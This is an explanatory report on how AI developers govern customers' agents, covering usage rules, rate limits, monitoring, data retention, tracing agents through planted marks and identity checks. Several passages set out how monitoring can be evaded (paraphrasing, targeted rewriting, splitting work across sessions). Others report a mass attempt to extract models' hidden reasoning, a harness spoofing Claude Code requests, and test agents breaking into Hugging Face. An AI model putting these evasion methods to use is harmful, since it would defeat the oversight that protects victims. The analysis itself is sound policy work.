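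Anthropic first published this guidance in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that rapid progress in agents had brought new risks, including malware and cyberattacks. It also mentions that Anthropic had released its own agent tools and that its models powered many of the world's leading coding agents. Anthropic would have lost a large part of its business by banning agents, so it's no surprise that it regulated their uses instead.

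A developer that sold no agents and wanted none on its model could still ban them. OpenAI already reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. An explicit ban would let the developer close an account without showing that the agent was harmful. It would also probably deter large companies, which have lawyers and don't want to lose a supplier. It would do much less to deter someone who expects never to get caught, and the developer would still have to work out which customers were running agents.

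### Can customers use a closed model to develop other agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from training certain models on outputs from the companies' own models. This rule might indirectly affect a customer who wants to build agents and uses a closed model to help create a different system.

OpenAI has for years restricted customers from using its services to develop competing models, though the wording has changed. An early version of its *Enterprise agreement* barred customers from using the services to develop large-scale models that compete with OpenAI. Its *Business terms* (2023) restricted the use of outputs to develop competing AI models, and gave customers the right to build OpenAI's models into their own applications.

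The much more detailed November 2026 policy bars customers from using OpenAI's models or outputs to produce training material or signals for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's models or services. This includes writing training tasks, building reinforcement-learning environments (settings in which a model learns through trial and error), scoring another model's answers and choosing which examples to train on. The rule also applies to contractors who do any of this for others. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

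The revision followed a large attempt to extract such material. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July 2026 more than 4,000 accounts sent OpenAI 16,000 requests designed to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working they leave out of the final answer. OpenAI says the aim was to train another model on this reasoning. It calls the new wording a clarification of existing restrictions, which seems fair given the older agreements.

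The rule allows many ways of building agents. A software firm that asks GPT to write a scaffold, choose its tools and improve its standing instructions has not trained a model. OpenAI expressly allows software and product development within the rule, and a scaffold is ordinary software. The firm seems to be within the rule even if the finished agent competes with Codex, because the rule restricts training models that would replace OpenAI's models or services. The firm could also have GPT design an agent that runs on an open-weight model, as long as it left that model unchanged.

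The firm would break the rule, however, if it recorded its GPT agent at work and trained an open-weight model on the recordings so that it could stop paying OpenAI, because that model is plainly meant as a substitute. It would also break the rule if it collected the recordings for another purpose, such as comparing two agents, and later sold them to a company that trained such a model on them. OpenAI permits evaluation, but the restriction still applies if someone later uses the outputs for this kind of training.

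The case is harder to judge if the firm trains a small model on GPT's answers to sort its email into folders. The model would replace something the firm used to buy from OpenAI, but few people would call an email sorter an alternative to GPT. Anthropic's rule is simpler and stricter. Customers may not use Claude's outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude.

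Another uncertain case is a rival AI company whose engineers use Codex to write the software that trains their next model. The older enterprise agreement bans using the services to "develop" competing models, which seems to cover this. The 2026 policy is about training material and signals, and a training program is arguably neither. OpenAI may still have a claim under a customer's own contract, since existing agreements continue to apply.

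The training rule therefore does little to prevent customers from building agents. They can build any number of agents with a closed model's help without doing anything the rule restricts. If customers obeyed it, the rule could slow the spread of open-weight models that make good agents, which would help a developer that wanted to leave the people it had cut off without an alternative.

### Could prior approval work today?

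Prior approval, which OpenAI gave up in 2022, is the only method discussed so far that requires customers to describe their agent before it runs. A reviewer could catch an honest customer's bad design, such as a recruitment agent that rejects applicants with no human involved, or a support agent with more access to customer records than it needs. A dishonest customer would have to lie, but the developer could then compare the written description with the account's traffic. If a customer described a recipe assistant and the account sent requests about how to get into a company's network, the developer would have good reason to look closer.

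Review would cost much more now than in 2021. OpenAI had 300 live applications after nine months, or little more than one a day. If a developer now received a million applications a year and spent an hour reviewing each, it would need about 590 reviewers working 1,700 hours a year. A large AI company could afford that. The delay might bother customers more than the expense would bother the developer, especially if a rival didn't review applications.

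But those 590 people could review each agent only once, and agents change. If every customer changed its agent once a month and each change needed a new review, the developer would need about 7,000 reviewers. Many customers edit their agents' instructions several times a day. A developer could ask them to resubmit only major changes, but then the customer would decide what counts as major.

The developer also wouldn't see some changes, such as the bakery's owner rewriting `draft_order` so that it pays for the flour. And an approved agent can become more capable without its owner changing anything, whenever the developer releases a better model.

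For many products, the reviewer couldn't know what the agent would do even on its first day. Coding agents take instructions from their users, as Project December let its users create characters. This may be why OpenAI wanted Rohrer to remove custom chatbots, since approving a product that lets users write their own means approving whatever they write. The same condition would allow narrow agents, like the bakery's, but rule out general-purpose assistants, which are often the most useful.

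A developer could try to enforce its approval technically by registering each customer's standing instructions and list of tools, and having its server reject any request that didn't match them. This would stop a customer from openly adding a network-scanning tool to an approved recipe assistant, but the customer could still change the code behind an approved tool or put new instructions in the part of the request reserved for user input. Customers would also need unregistered access to develop anything, which would bring back the gap in OpenAI's original review.

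Prior approval is more practical when there are fewer applicants and the developer has a particular reason to worry about them. OpenAI now requires it for national security and law enforcement uses, and both OpenAI and Anthropic release some sensitive capabilities only to customers they have vetted. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, such as routers that pass requests to whichever model a user picks. This could help keep out banned customers, who might otherwise get access through such a service. But OpenAI doesn't require approval just for building a model into one's own product, which is what most people who sell agents do.

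## Do rate limits and prices hold agents back?

A single agent stays well below the rate limits OpenAI and Anthropic set for paying customers, and a 50-step job costs a few dollars. The limits matter more to customers who want to run hundreds of agents at once. Prices can matter too, as users of third-party agent tools found in 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting them run those tools on its flat-rate subscriptions.

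### Requests, tokens and tiers

Rate limits cap both the number of requests and the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Under a limit of 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute, a customer could not send 61 short questions in a minute, or two 60,000-token documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic sort customers into tiers and move them up automatically. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer's tier depends on how much credit it has bought in total. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the tier depends on usage history and account standing. Each tier has a monthly spending cap. The table shows the standard limits in November 2026 for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

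| Tier | Credit bought to qualify | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | no set amount | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million (input only) |
| Anthropic Build | no set amount | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million (input only) |
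| Anthropic Scale | no set amount | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million (input only) |

Both companies give misuse as one reason for these limits. OpenAI's example is someone who floods the API with requests to disrupt the service, which is very different from an agent working through a task. The other reasons are to share capacity fairly and keep the servers from overloading.

### What a 50-step job costs

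Suppose an agent's first request contains b tokens, and each step adds s tokens to the transcript, which the scaffold resends every time. The second request then contains b + s tokens, the third b + 2s, and so on. Over n requests, the total input is

nb + sn(n − 1)/2 tokens.

An agent that makes 50 requests, starting at 2,000 tokens and growing by 1,000 each time, sends 1.325 million tokens in total. At $4 per million, the input costs $5.30, before the charge for the model's replies.

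The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so long jobs get expensive quickly. Over 500 steps, the same agent would use about 126 million tokens and cost $503. But if the scaffold cut the transcript back to a short summary every 50 steps, much as Codex does with long transcripts, the 500-step job would cost about ten times $5.30, or $53.

Caching saves even more. The developer's server stores its work on the transcript so far, and the developer charges less when the customer sends that text again. Anthropic charges "a fraction of the base input price" for text read from the cache. If that fraction were a tenth and the scaffold cached everything it could, the 50-step job would cost about 71 cents, with 51,000 new tokens billed at the full price and 1.274 million cached tokens at the reduced price.

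The rate limits would hardly affect this job. Even without caching, all 50 requests together use less input than a customer on Anthropic's Start tier may send in one minute. OpenAI's Build tier limit would spread the requests over about 80 seconds, but the job would take longer than that anyway. If each step takes ten seconds for the model to reply and the tools to run, the job takes a little over eight minutes and makes six requests a minute, while both companies allow thousands. Anthropic also doesn't count text read from the cache towards the limit on Opus 5.5, so with full caching the job would use only 51,000 tokens of that limit.

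### What limit would stop one agent?

A developer could set much lower limits. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a current model, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed five requests and 20,000 tokens a minute, and 300,000 tokens a day. The 50-step agent would be blocked at its 20th request, which contains 21,000 tokens and so exceeds the per-minute limit. But if its scaffold trimmed every request to 5,000 tokens, the agent could make 60 requests a day and finish its 50 steps in about 13 minutes. It would probably do worse work, because it would keep losing track of what it had already done.

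The bakery's agent needs only three short requests to order its flour. A rate limit would stop it only if the developer allowed fewer than three requests a day, and nobody would pay for an API with that limit.

A limit of 300,000 tokens a day would also be a serious problem for customers without agents. An accounting firm that uses 2,000 tokens per invoice could process 150 invoices a day. A lawyer whose program sends a 60,000-token contract with every question could ask about five questions a day. A shop whose support chat handles 1,000 conversations a day, at 10,000 tokens each, would need 10 million tokens a day, as much as seven or eight of the 50-step jobs. Customers without agents often serve many people from one account, so they can need far more capacity than someone with a single agent.

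Raising prices has the same drawback. At ten times the price, the 50-step job would cost $53 without caching. A software company might pay that if the job saved an engineer a day's work, but the shop would probably shut down its chat.

Prices restrain some companies. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by mid-May ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI token budgets for the year. That may have made them more careful about which agents they ran, but they could still build agents.

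### Hundreds of agents at once

Without caching, the 50-step agent uses about 160,000 input tokens a minute on average, so an account on Anthropic's Start tier could run 12 at once. With full caching, it could run about 300, if the replies were short enough to stay within a separate output limit. An account on the Scale tier could run about 1,600.

The spending caps are tighter. Each cached agent costs about $5 an hour if it runs jobs back to back. At that rate, 300 agents would reach the Start tier's $500 cap in about 20 minutes, and 1,600 would reach the Scale tier's $200,000 cap in about a day. Over a month, $200,000 pays for about 54 agents working around the clock. Customers who want to spend more have to arrange it with Anthropic's staff, who can ask what the agents are for.

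OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow. Once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises it to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and may reject requests if traffic rises faster. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. This could give OpenAI time to notice a large fleet of agents before it reached full size.

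But both companies apply their limits to an organisation's account, so someone who opens ten accounts gets ten times the allowance unless the company works out that the accounts belong together. Anthropic slows this down by giving some new customers lower limits than standard, then raising those limits as the account builds up a history. This helps somewhat against networks of fraudulent accounts, but their operators can still wait for the limits to rise.

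For a developer that wants no agents at all, the few customers who run thousands of agents are a smaller problem than the thousands who run just one. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents continuously, had 3.2 million users by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*. Each user who connects it to a closed model through their own account gets a separate allowance, so together their agents could put a heavy load on the developer's servers without any user exceeding a limit.

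### The 2026 dispute over outside harnesses

OpenClaw was at the centre of the best real test so far of whether prices can hold agents back. Anthropic charges API customers for each token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, up to certain limits. At the start of 2026 the main individual plans cost $20, $100 and $200 a month. These plans were a bargain for heavy users. VentureBeat quotes one who reckoned that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

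Some outside harnesses let people get this bargain without Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, signed in with the user's subscription and made its requests look like they came from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said such tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. When something went wrong, users often blamed the model. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to restore them.

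In February Anthropic clarified in its documentation that developers who build products on Claude should use API keys, and may not offer a Claude login or send their users' requests through subscriptions. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still contained the rule in November.

Anthropic began enforcing it against OpenClaw on 4 April. In an email to customers, which firloop posted in the Hacker News thread *Tell HN*, Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that outside harnesses put on its systems. Subscribers could still use these tools with their Claude accounts, but would have to pay separately for the extra usage. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, and its *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) confirms that they could spend it in third-party products.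 Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the same reason in public, saying the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026). A commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that capacity couldn't be the real reason for the policy, because every plan already had five-hour and weekly limits, and Claude Code's own commands for repeated tasks could use up those limits just as well. The commenter thought Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. Another replied that Anthropic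 set its prices assuming most subscribers would use only a small part of their limits, whereas an OpenClaw agent could use six to eight times as much as a person.

The cost argument seems sound, though limited. According to The Next Web (2026), running one OpenClaw agent for a full day costs $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices. Running the 50-step agent repeatedly all day would cost about $920 without caching and about $120 with it, so a harness that caches badly can be several times as expensive to serve. Cherny said he had just submitted changes to OpenClaw to improve its caching.

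But Anthropic also favoured its own products, and in its email it openly gave priority to customers who used them. In October it began testing Duet, an assistant that keeps working while its user is away. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026) reports that Duet's work counts towards the user's ordinary plan limits. Anthropic was evidently willing to let its own agents run on subscriptions, though it could also make sure that they used its servers efficiently.

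Google took similar action against outside tools that ran on its subscriptions, but on 2 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw. OpenCode had already turned to OpenAI after the January block. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, some partner tools can now draw on a user's plan, up to a limit the user sets. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave subscribers a reason to take their agents to a competitor, and some considered running models on their own computers instead.

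Anthropic then partly retreated, proposing in May a separate monthly credit for outside tools and for running Claude Code from scripts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* puts the credit at $20 on the cheapest paid plan, with further use charged at API prices. On 15 June Anthropic paused the credit plan. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, third-party apps still drew on subscription limits for the time being. That didn't seem to apply to every harness. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in the coding agent Pi that Anthropic charged for such use by the token.

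Anthropic could enforce the subscription rule because it had written Claude Code, the program that subscribers were supposed to use. It knew what genuine Claude Code requests looked like and could reject imitations. API customers write their own programs, so a model developer that wanted to block agents on its API would have no approved program to compare their requests with.

Throughout the dispute, people could run OpenClaw and OpenCode on Claude if they paid API prices. For someone who had been running an agent all day on a $200 plan, this could be a huge increase, and some of them probably gave up. But customers could still build agents under Anthropic's rule, which only changed what they cost. Since October, Anthropic has given subscribers on its $100 and $200 plans the same amount in API credit each month and invited them to spend it on building their own apps and agents (*Monthly API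 credits for Max and Team plans*).

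## What can a developer see of a customer's agent?

A developer can usually tell when a customer is running an agent. It is much harder to tell whether the agent is doing harm, because the developer sees only the text that enters and leaves its model.

### What crosses the API boundary

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), when a customer runs an agent on the customer's own computers, the developer can log the input, output, time, account and session identifier for each call. The developer can't see the code behind the tools, any changes the customer's program makes to text before sending it, or what the agent does in the world.

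The inputs can still reveal a lot, because the scaffold sends the result of each action to the model. The bakery's second request, for example, contains the owner's goal and all three quotes.

But the developer can't check whether what the program reports is true. The bakery's requests could look the same whether `draft_order` saved an order or paid for it. The suppliers might not even exist, since a programmer testing an ordering tool could make up three quotes and get the same replies from the model.

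*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use agents, reports that the company couldn't determine whether customers' programs had made the financial trades Claude ordered. Anthropic also believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. An agent that seemed unsupervised might have had a person checking its work in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't observe.

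### Recognising agents and recognising harm

Most agents are easy to recognise because their builders declare the tools, and a simple program can count the tool calls. A customer can avoid declaring tools by having the model write its actions as ordinary text, but the traffic may still look like an agent's. For example, requests may arrive every ten seconds through the night, each repeating the previous one with a little text added, which few people would do by hand.

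A single tool call doesn't prove that a customer has built an agent, and even a cut-off such as three tool calls in a row without a message from a person would be hard to apply. Anthropic used Claude to classify whether a human was involved in each tool call it studied. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, because many transcripts contain text from people who weren't steering the agent, such as customers whose emails it was answering.

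Recognising an agent does little to help a developer that only wants to stop harmful ones. Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic judged the vast majority to be low-risk, and only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It did not publish the share of all its API traffic that comes from agents, or the share of agents that do harm. It also left out activities that few customers engaged in, which would include rare kinds of misuse. Still, closing accounts just for running agents would mostly cut off programmers.

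To find harmful agents, the developer has to work out their purpose, but the same steps often serve both lawful and criminal purposes. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to look for weaknesses in its network. The firm's agent lists the machines it can reach, checks which ones run outdated software and tries some common passwords. A thief's agent might do the same. The firm has the hospital's permission, but the developer doesn't see the contract, and the thief can claim to have one too.

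Even when a developer can see an agent's tool calls, it can be hard to tell an attack from a security evaluation. Anthropic had Claude rate each tool call's risk from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. One of the riskiest groups, with an average of 6.0, consisted of calls in which agents built hidden ways to steal API keys and disguised them as normal software features. But Anthropic expected many of the calls in its riskiest groups to be security evaluations.

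### How monitoring works

Developers monitor their traffic in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of it they consider at once.

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores an exchange for signs of a particular kind of misuse. It can run before the reply goes out, so the developer can block it. Some classifiers read the text. Others read the large model's internal activity as it processes the text, which takes less computation because the large model has already done most of the processing. A classifier might well catch a request to write ransomware. It would have more trouble with a request to check which of the hospital's machines run outdated software, because that is a routine task for a network administrator.

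The developer can also look at a whole session. It could have a model summarise hundreds of steps in a sentence or two, such as "the agent found an outdated server, got in and copied patient records", which a person can judge much faster than the full transcript. Since scaffolds resend their transcripts, a single late request may contain most of the information needed for monitoring. But a scaffold may shorten the transcript, divide the job among several agents or send each task separately, as BabyAGI did. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, except for Claude Code, because it had written that program.

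A developer can detect some misuse only by comparing accounts. The 4,000 accounts that tried to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning sent about four requests each, so none would have stood out by volume. Comparing an account's current activity with its past activity can also reveal a stolen key. If the bakery's account normally makes three requests a week and then starts probing a bank's website at night, the developer has good reason to think that someone else is using it.

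Finally, the developer's staff can read what the automated systems flag. They can look up the customer's business, ask the customer for an explanation, and decide whether to issue a warning or close the account. Staff are better than classifiers at recognising an innocent explanation, but they are much slower and far too few to read everything.

### One harmful session in 100,000

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful agents are rare. Suppose customers run 10 million agent sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 100 harmless sessions for every harmful one they found.

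About 99% of these alarms would be wrong, so the developer couldn't reasonably close accounts based on them alone. But it could have people check them. Checking 10,100 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people.

Speed is a bigger problem. The 50-step job from the discussion of rate limits takes a little over eight minutes. If a reviewer opens the case two hours later, the agent has probably finished, and closing the account can only prevent the next job. The developer could pause every flagged session until someone checked it, but that would stop the agents of about 10,000 honest customers a day.

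A second automated check could help. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 100 false and 94 true alarms would remain, which reviewers could deal with quickly. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and the hospital's security firm might well set off both.

The developer could also concentrate on the customers most likely to cause harm. If one in 1,000 sessions that probe networks were harmful, the same classifier would raise only about one false alarm in those sessions for each true one. However, its false alarm rate would probably be higher there than elsewhere, because lawful security work looks more like an attack than other lawful uses do.

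A detection rate of 99% is also optimistic when people are trying to hide what they are doing. If the classifier detected only half of the harmful sessions, the developer would miss 50 a day and still have about 10,000 false alarms to check.

### Zero data retention and cloud partners

A developer can compare a customer's requests from one week to the next only if it keeps them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain customers' prompts and the model's replies. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which excludes this content from the logs.

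According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems still check the traffic of customers with zero data retention, but they have judged each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks only become visible across several interactions, for example when people coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. If each part of a harmful project looks ordinary, a system that examines one part and then discards it is unlikely to notice the project. And because the transcript isn't kept, no one can go back to it if a victim complains a week later.

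A developer may also see less when it sells a model through a cloud company such as Amazon. The customer's account is then with the cloud company, which runs the model on its own servers and may be the only one that can look for patterns in the traffic. For some models, the developer requires customers to share data with it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 unless the customer has switched on this data sharing.

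Amazon's requirement reflects a rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 with Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Anthropic would keep all prompts and replies, including those sent through cloud partners, for at least 30 days, then delete them unless it needed them for a safety investigation or had to keep them by law. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that this overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Customers who couldn't accept the rule could keep using Anthropic's earlier models without retention, but not Fable 5.

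Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the rule on the grounds that the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks across several sessions and accounts. It also describes the burdens the rule would have placed on customers. A company that lets another business store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts with them. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have to follow strict rules about who may read certain documents, and those rules might exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

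Anthropic relaxed its 30-day data retention rule less than three months after launching Fable 5, following what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls enterprise pushback. It announced a system that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors for their own internal applications with zero data retention. The 30-day rule still applied to everyone else in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

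OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' approaches as opposites, but they have since moved closer together. One important difference is who receives the alerts. Anthropic's system sends them to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's system sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

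Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if a bank's key has been stolen or one of its employees is misusing the model. If the customer itself is the attacker, the alert only warns it that its activity has been flagged. This may not matter much as long as developers offer such arrangements only to established companies. If a fraudster opened an account with a stolen credit card, the developer would keep the standard 30 days of logs.

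OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer on particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

### Tools on the developer's servers

A developer sees much more of an agent when it runs the agent's tools itself. OpenAI, for example, can run a customer's commands in containers, which are closed-off computing environments on its own servers. It then knows which command ran and what happened without relying on a report from the customer's program. It can also refuse a command, limit which websites the container may reach, or shut the container down during a job. If the bakery's agent ordered flour through a browser on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could see the payment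 page and hold the payment until the owner approved it.

The developer can't see what happens inside other people's computers when the agent contacts them. OpenAI could see the agent's browser send an order to the flour supplier, but not what the supplier did with it. Some of the evidence also disappears quickly, since OpenAI deletes a container's files when the container expires.

A developer could insist that customers use only hosted tools, and reject any request that describes other tools. This would help with honest customers whose agents go wrong, because the developer could block a bad action before it happened. But many of these customers would have to rebuild parts of their systems, since most tool-use traffic on Anthropic's API involves tools that customers run themselves. A clinic whose agent books appointments, for example, would have to give the developer's servers access to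 its booking system.

Hosted tools would show the developer less about dishonest customers' agents, because those customers could go back to having the model write its actions as ordinary text. Hosted tools could still help the developer stop an attacker who uses them for convenience.

### Tracing an agent to an account

The victim of an attack sees what the model's developer misses. A company may watch an agent break into its servers without knowing whose model the agent runs on. The developer may have the whole transcript in its logs, among millions of others, but not know that anyone is looking for it.

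Developers can have trouble tracing even their own agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to them until 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI could inspect these agents far more closely than a customer's, so tracing a customer's agent could take even longer. However, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products, which were off during the test, would have detected the attack.

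Chocron and colleagues propose a way to combine the two halves of the evidence. The victim goes to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks each developer to search its logs from around that time. The developer gets a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can investigate these itself or pass them to the authority, which never sees the sessions that didn't match.

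Suppose an agent is trying to trick a pensioner into sending money. The police could reply in her name and mention an invented reference number, KX-48213. To answer, the agent has to send the message to the model, so the number appears in the developer's log next to the scammer's account. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the police have to guess where it will go next, perhaps by leaving a marked file on a machine it is likely to enter. If they guess wrong, they would find nothing, but they wouldn't incriminate anyone either.

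The scammer could defeat this by having another program paraphrase every message before it reaches the model, which might remove the number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested marks based on the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The authority draws k features at random from a longer list and keeps them secret. The developer's classifier counts a session as a match if it finds at least m of them. The combination should be much rarer than any single feature, which may be common.

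They tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic chats and rewrote some messages to contain the chosen features. For web browsing, they marked 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they built 15 practice websites with marks on some of the pages and had an agent attack them.

Exact codes worked very well when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every code planted in a conversation or in a practice website's responses. On ordinary web pages, finding a code depended on whether the agent's software kept the part of the page containing it. Codes in each of the eight best positions survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the page's content first.

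The next table shows the results for marks based on meaning and style, with five features drawn each time. The third column is for an operator who paraphrases everything, and the fourth is for an operator who knows the full list of possible features and rewrites any they find. The last column shows how often an unmarked session matched by mistake.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
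|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (m = 4) | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations (m = 3) | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking (m = 4) | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Paraphrasing alone made little difference except in conversations. Targeted rewriting also did much more damage in conversations than on web pages, probably because a short message expresses each feature in only one or two places, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text.

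In theory, the secret draw should make evasion difficult. There were 30 possible features for conversations, and with k = 5 and m = 3 the operator has to remove at least three of the five in use. It would escape detection only half the time if it removed a fixed set of 15 features from every message, and it would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. But the results in the table suggest that an operator can rewrite most of the features if it is willing to degrade its messages. With nine features, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and lost about 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. A scammer could probably tolerate longer messages, but losing the victim's bank details would be a serious handicap.

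The operator could also discard every message that contained enough of the listed features to match. This would prevent all matches, but in the strictest tests that Chocron and colleagues report, it meant discarding 84% of unmarked conversations and more than 40% of unmarked web pages and hacking sessions.

False matches are a more serious problem for the authority. In the strict version of the conversation test, the developer found 79% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others. If a million sessions were active when the agent read the message, about 2,000 innocent sessions would match. The authority could send another message with a new set of features and keep only the sessions that matched both times. If the errors were independent, about four innocent sessions would remain, but the chance of finding the agent's session would fall to 62%. The developer's staff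 could then read the remaining sessions.

The tests have other weaknesses. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking agent used a small open-weight model that a serious attacker would be unlikely to choose. The false match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifiers may have found more features in them because there was more text.

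The method also depends on the developer keeping logs for at least a short time. Under zero data retention there may be nothing to search, and if a suspect controls the logs' encryption keys, the developer might need the suspect's help to read them. A match identifies only an account, so if the scammer was using an API key stolen from the bakery, the search would lead the police to the bakery.

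## Do identity checks and vetting keep refused customers out?

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to open another account, but they don't stop that customer from using an account someone else opened. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three AI companies had used Claude more than 16 million times through fraudulent accounts, even though Anthropic didn't offer Claude in their country. Developers can vet a small group of customers much more strictly, and they now do so when they release models that are especially good at hacking.

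### What a check proves

A working payment card proves little about who the customer is, because whoever typed in the number may have stolen it. Anthropic's November 2026 usage policy forbids customers from using stolen data or false payment details to get paid features, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

A business check shows that a company exists. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for a company's legal name, address, tax or registration number, and evidence that the applicant is allowed to act for it. OpenAI can compare these with official records and screen the company for risk. It may also ask what the company does or how it intends to use the models, but for this it relies largely on what the customer says. Someone who wants to hide behind a company can register a new one.

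In an identity check, a person photographs an original government document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie. If the faces match, the developer can be fairly confident that the document belongs to the person who sent it. This is the most useful of the three checks for enforcing a ban, because a passport and a face are much harder to replace than a card or a company.

But the customer passes the check once, and after that the API key works for anyone who has it. The bakery's owner could verify herself in a few minutes, and her program could then send requests for years without another check. If a thief copied the key, the thief's requests would still appear to the developer to come from her. A company under sanctions could also hire a consultant in a permitted country to open an account for it. The consultant would show a real passport and business registration, and the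 developer wouldn't know who was reading the replies.

These checks can help with exclusion, and they can make interruption last longer if the person behind a closed account can't open another. They don't help with prevention, because none of them shows the developer whether a customer is building an agent.

### Who has to show ID

OpenAI has used ID checks for some API customers since 2025. That April, Singh reported in Business Standard that OpenAI was planning to require a government ID from organisations that wanted certain upcoming models. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. By August 2026 OpenAI had tightened this limit to one account or organisation per person.

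The change makes a large network of verified accounts much harder to set up. One person could verify four or five organisations a year under the old rule, so verifying 20,000 within a year would have required 4,000 to 5,000 people's IDs. The new rule raises that to 20,000.

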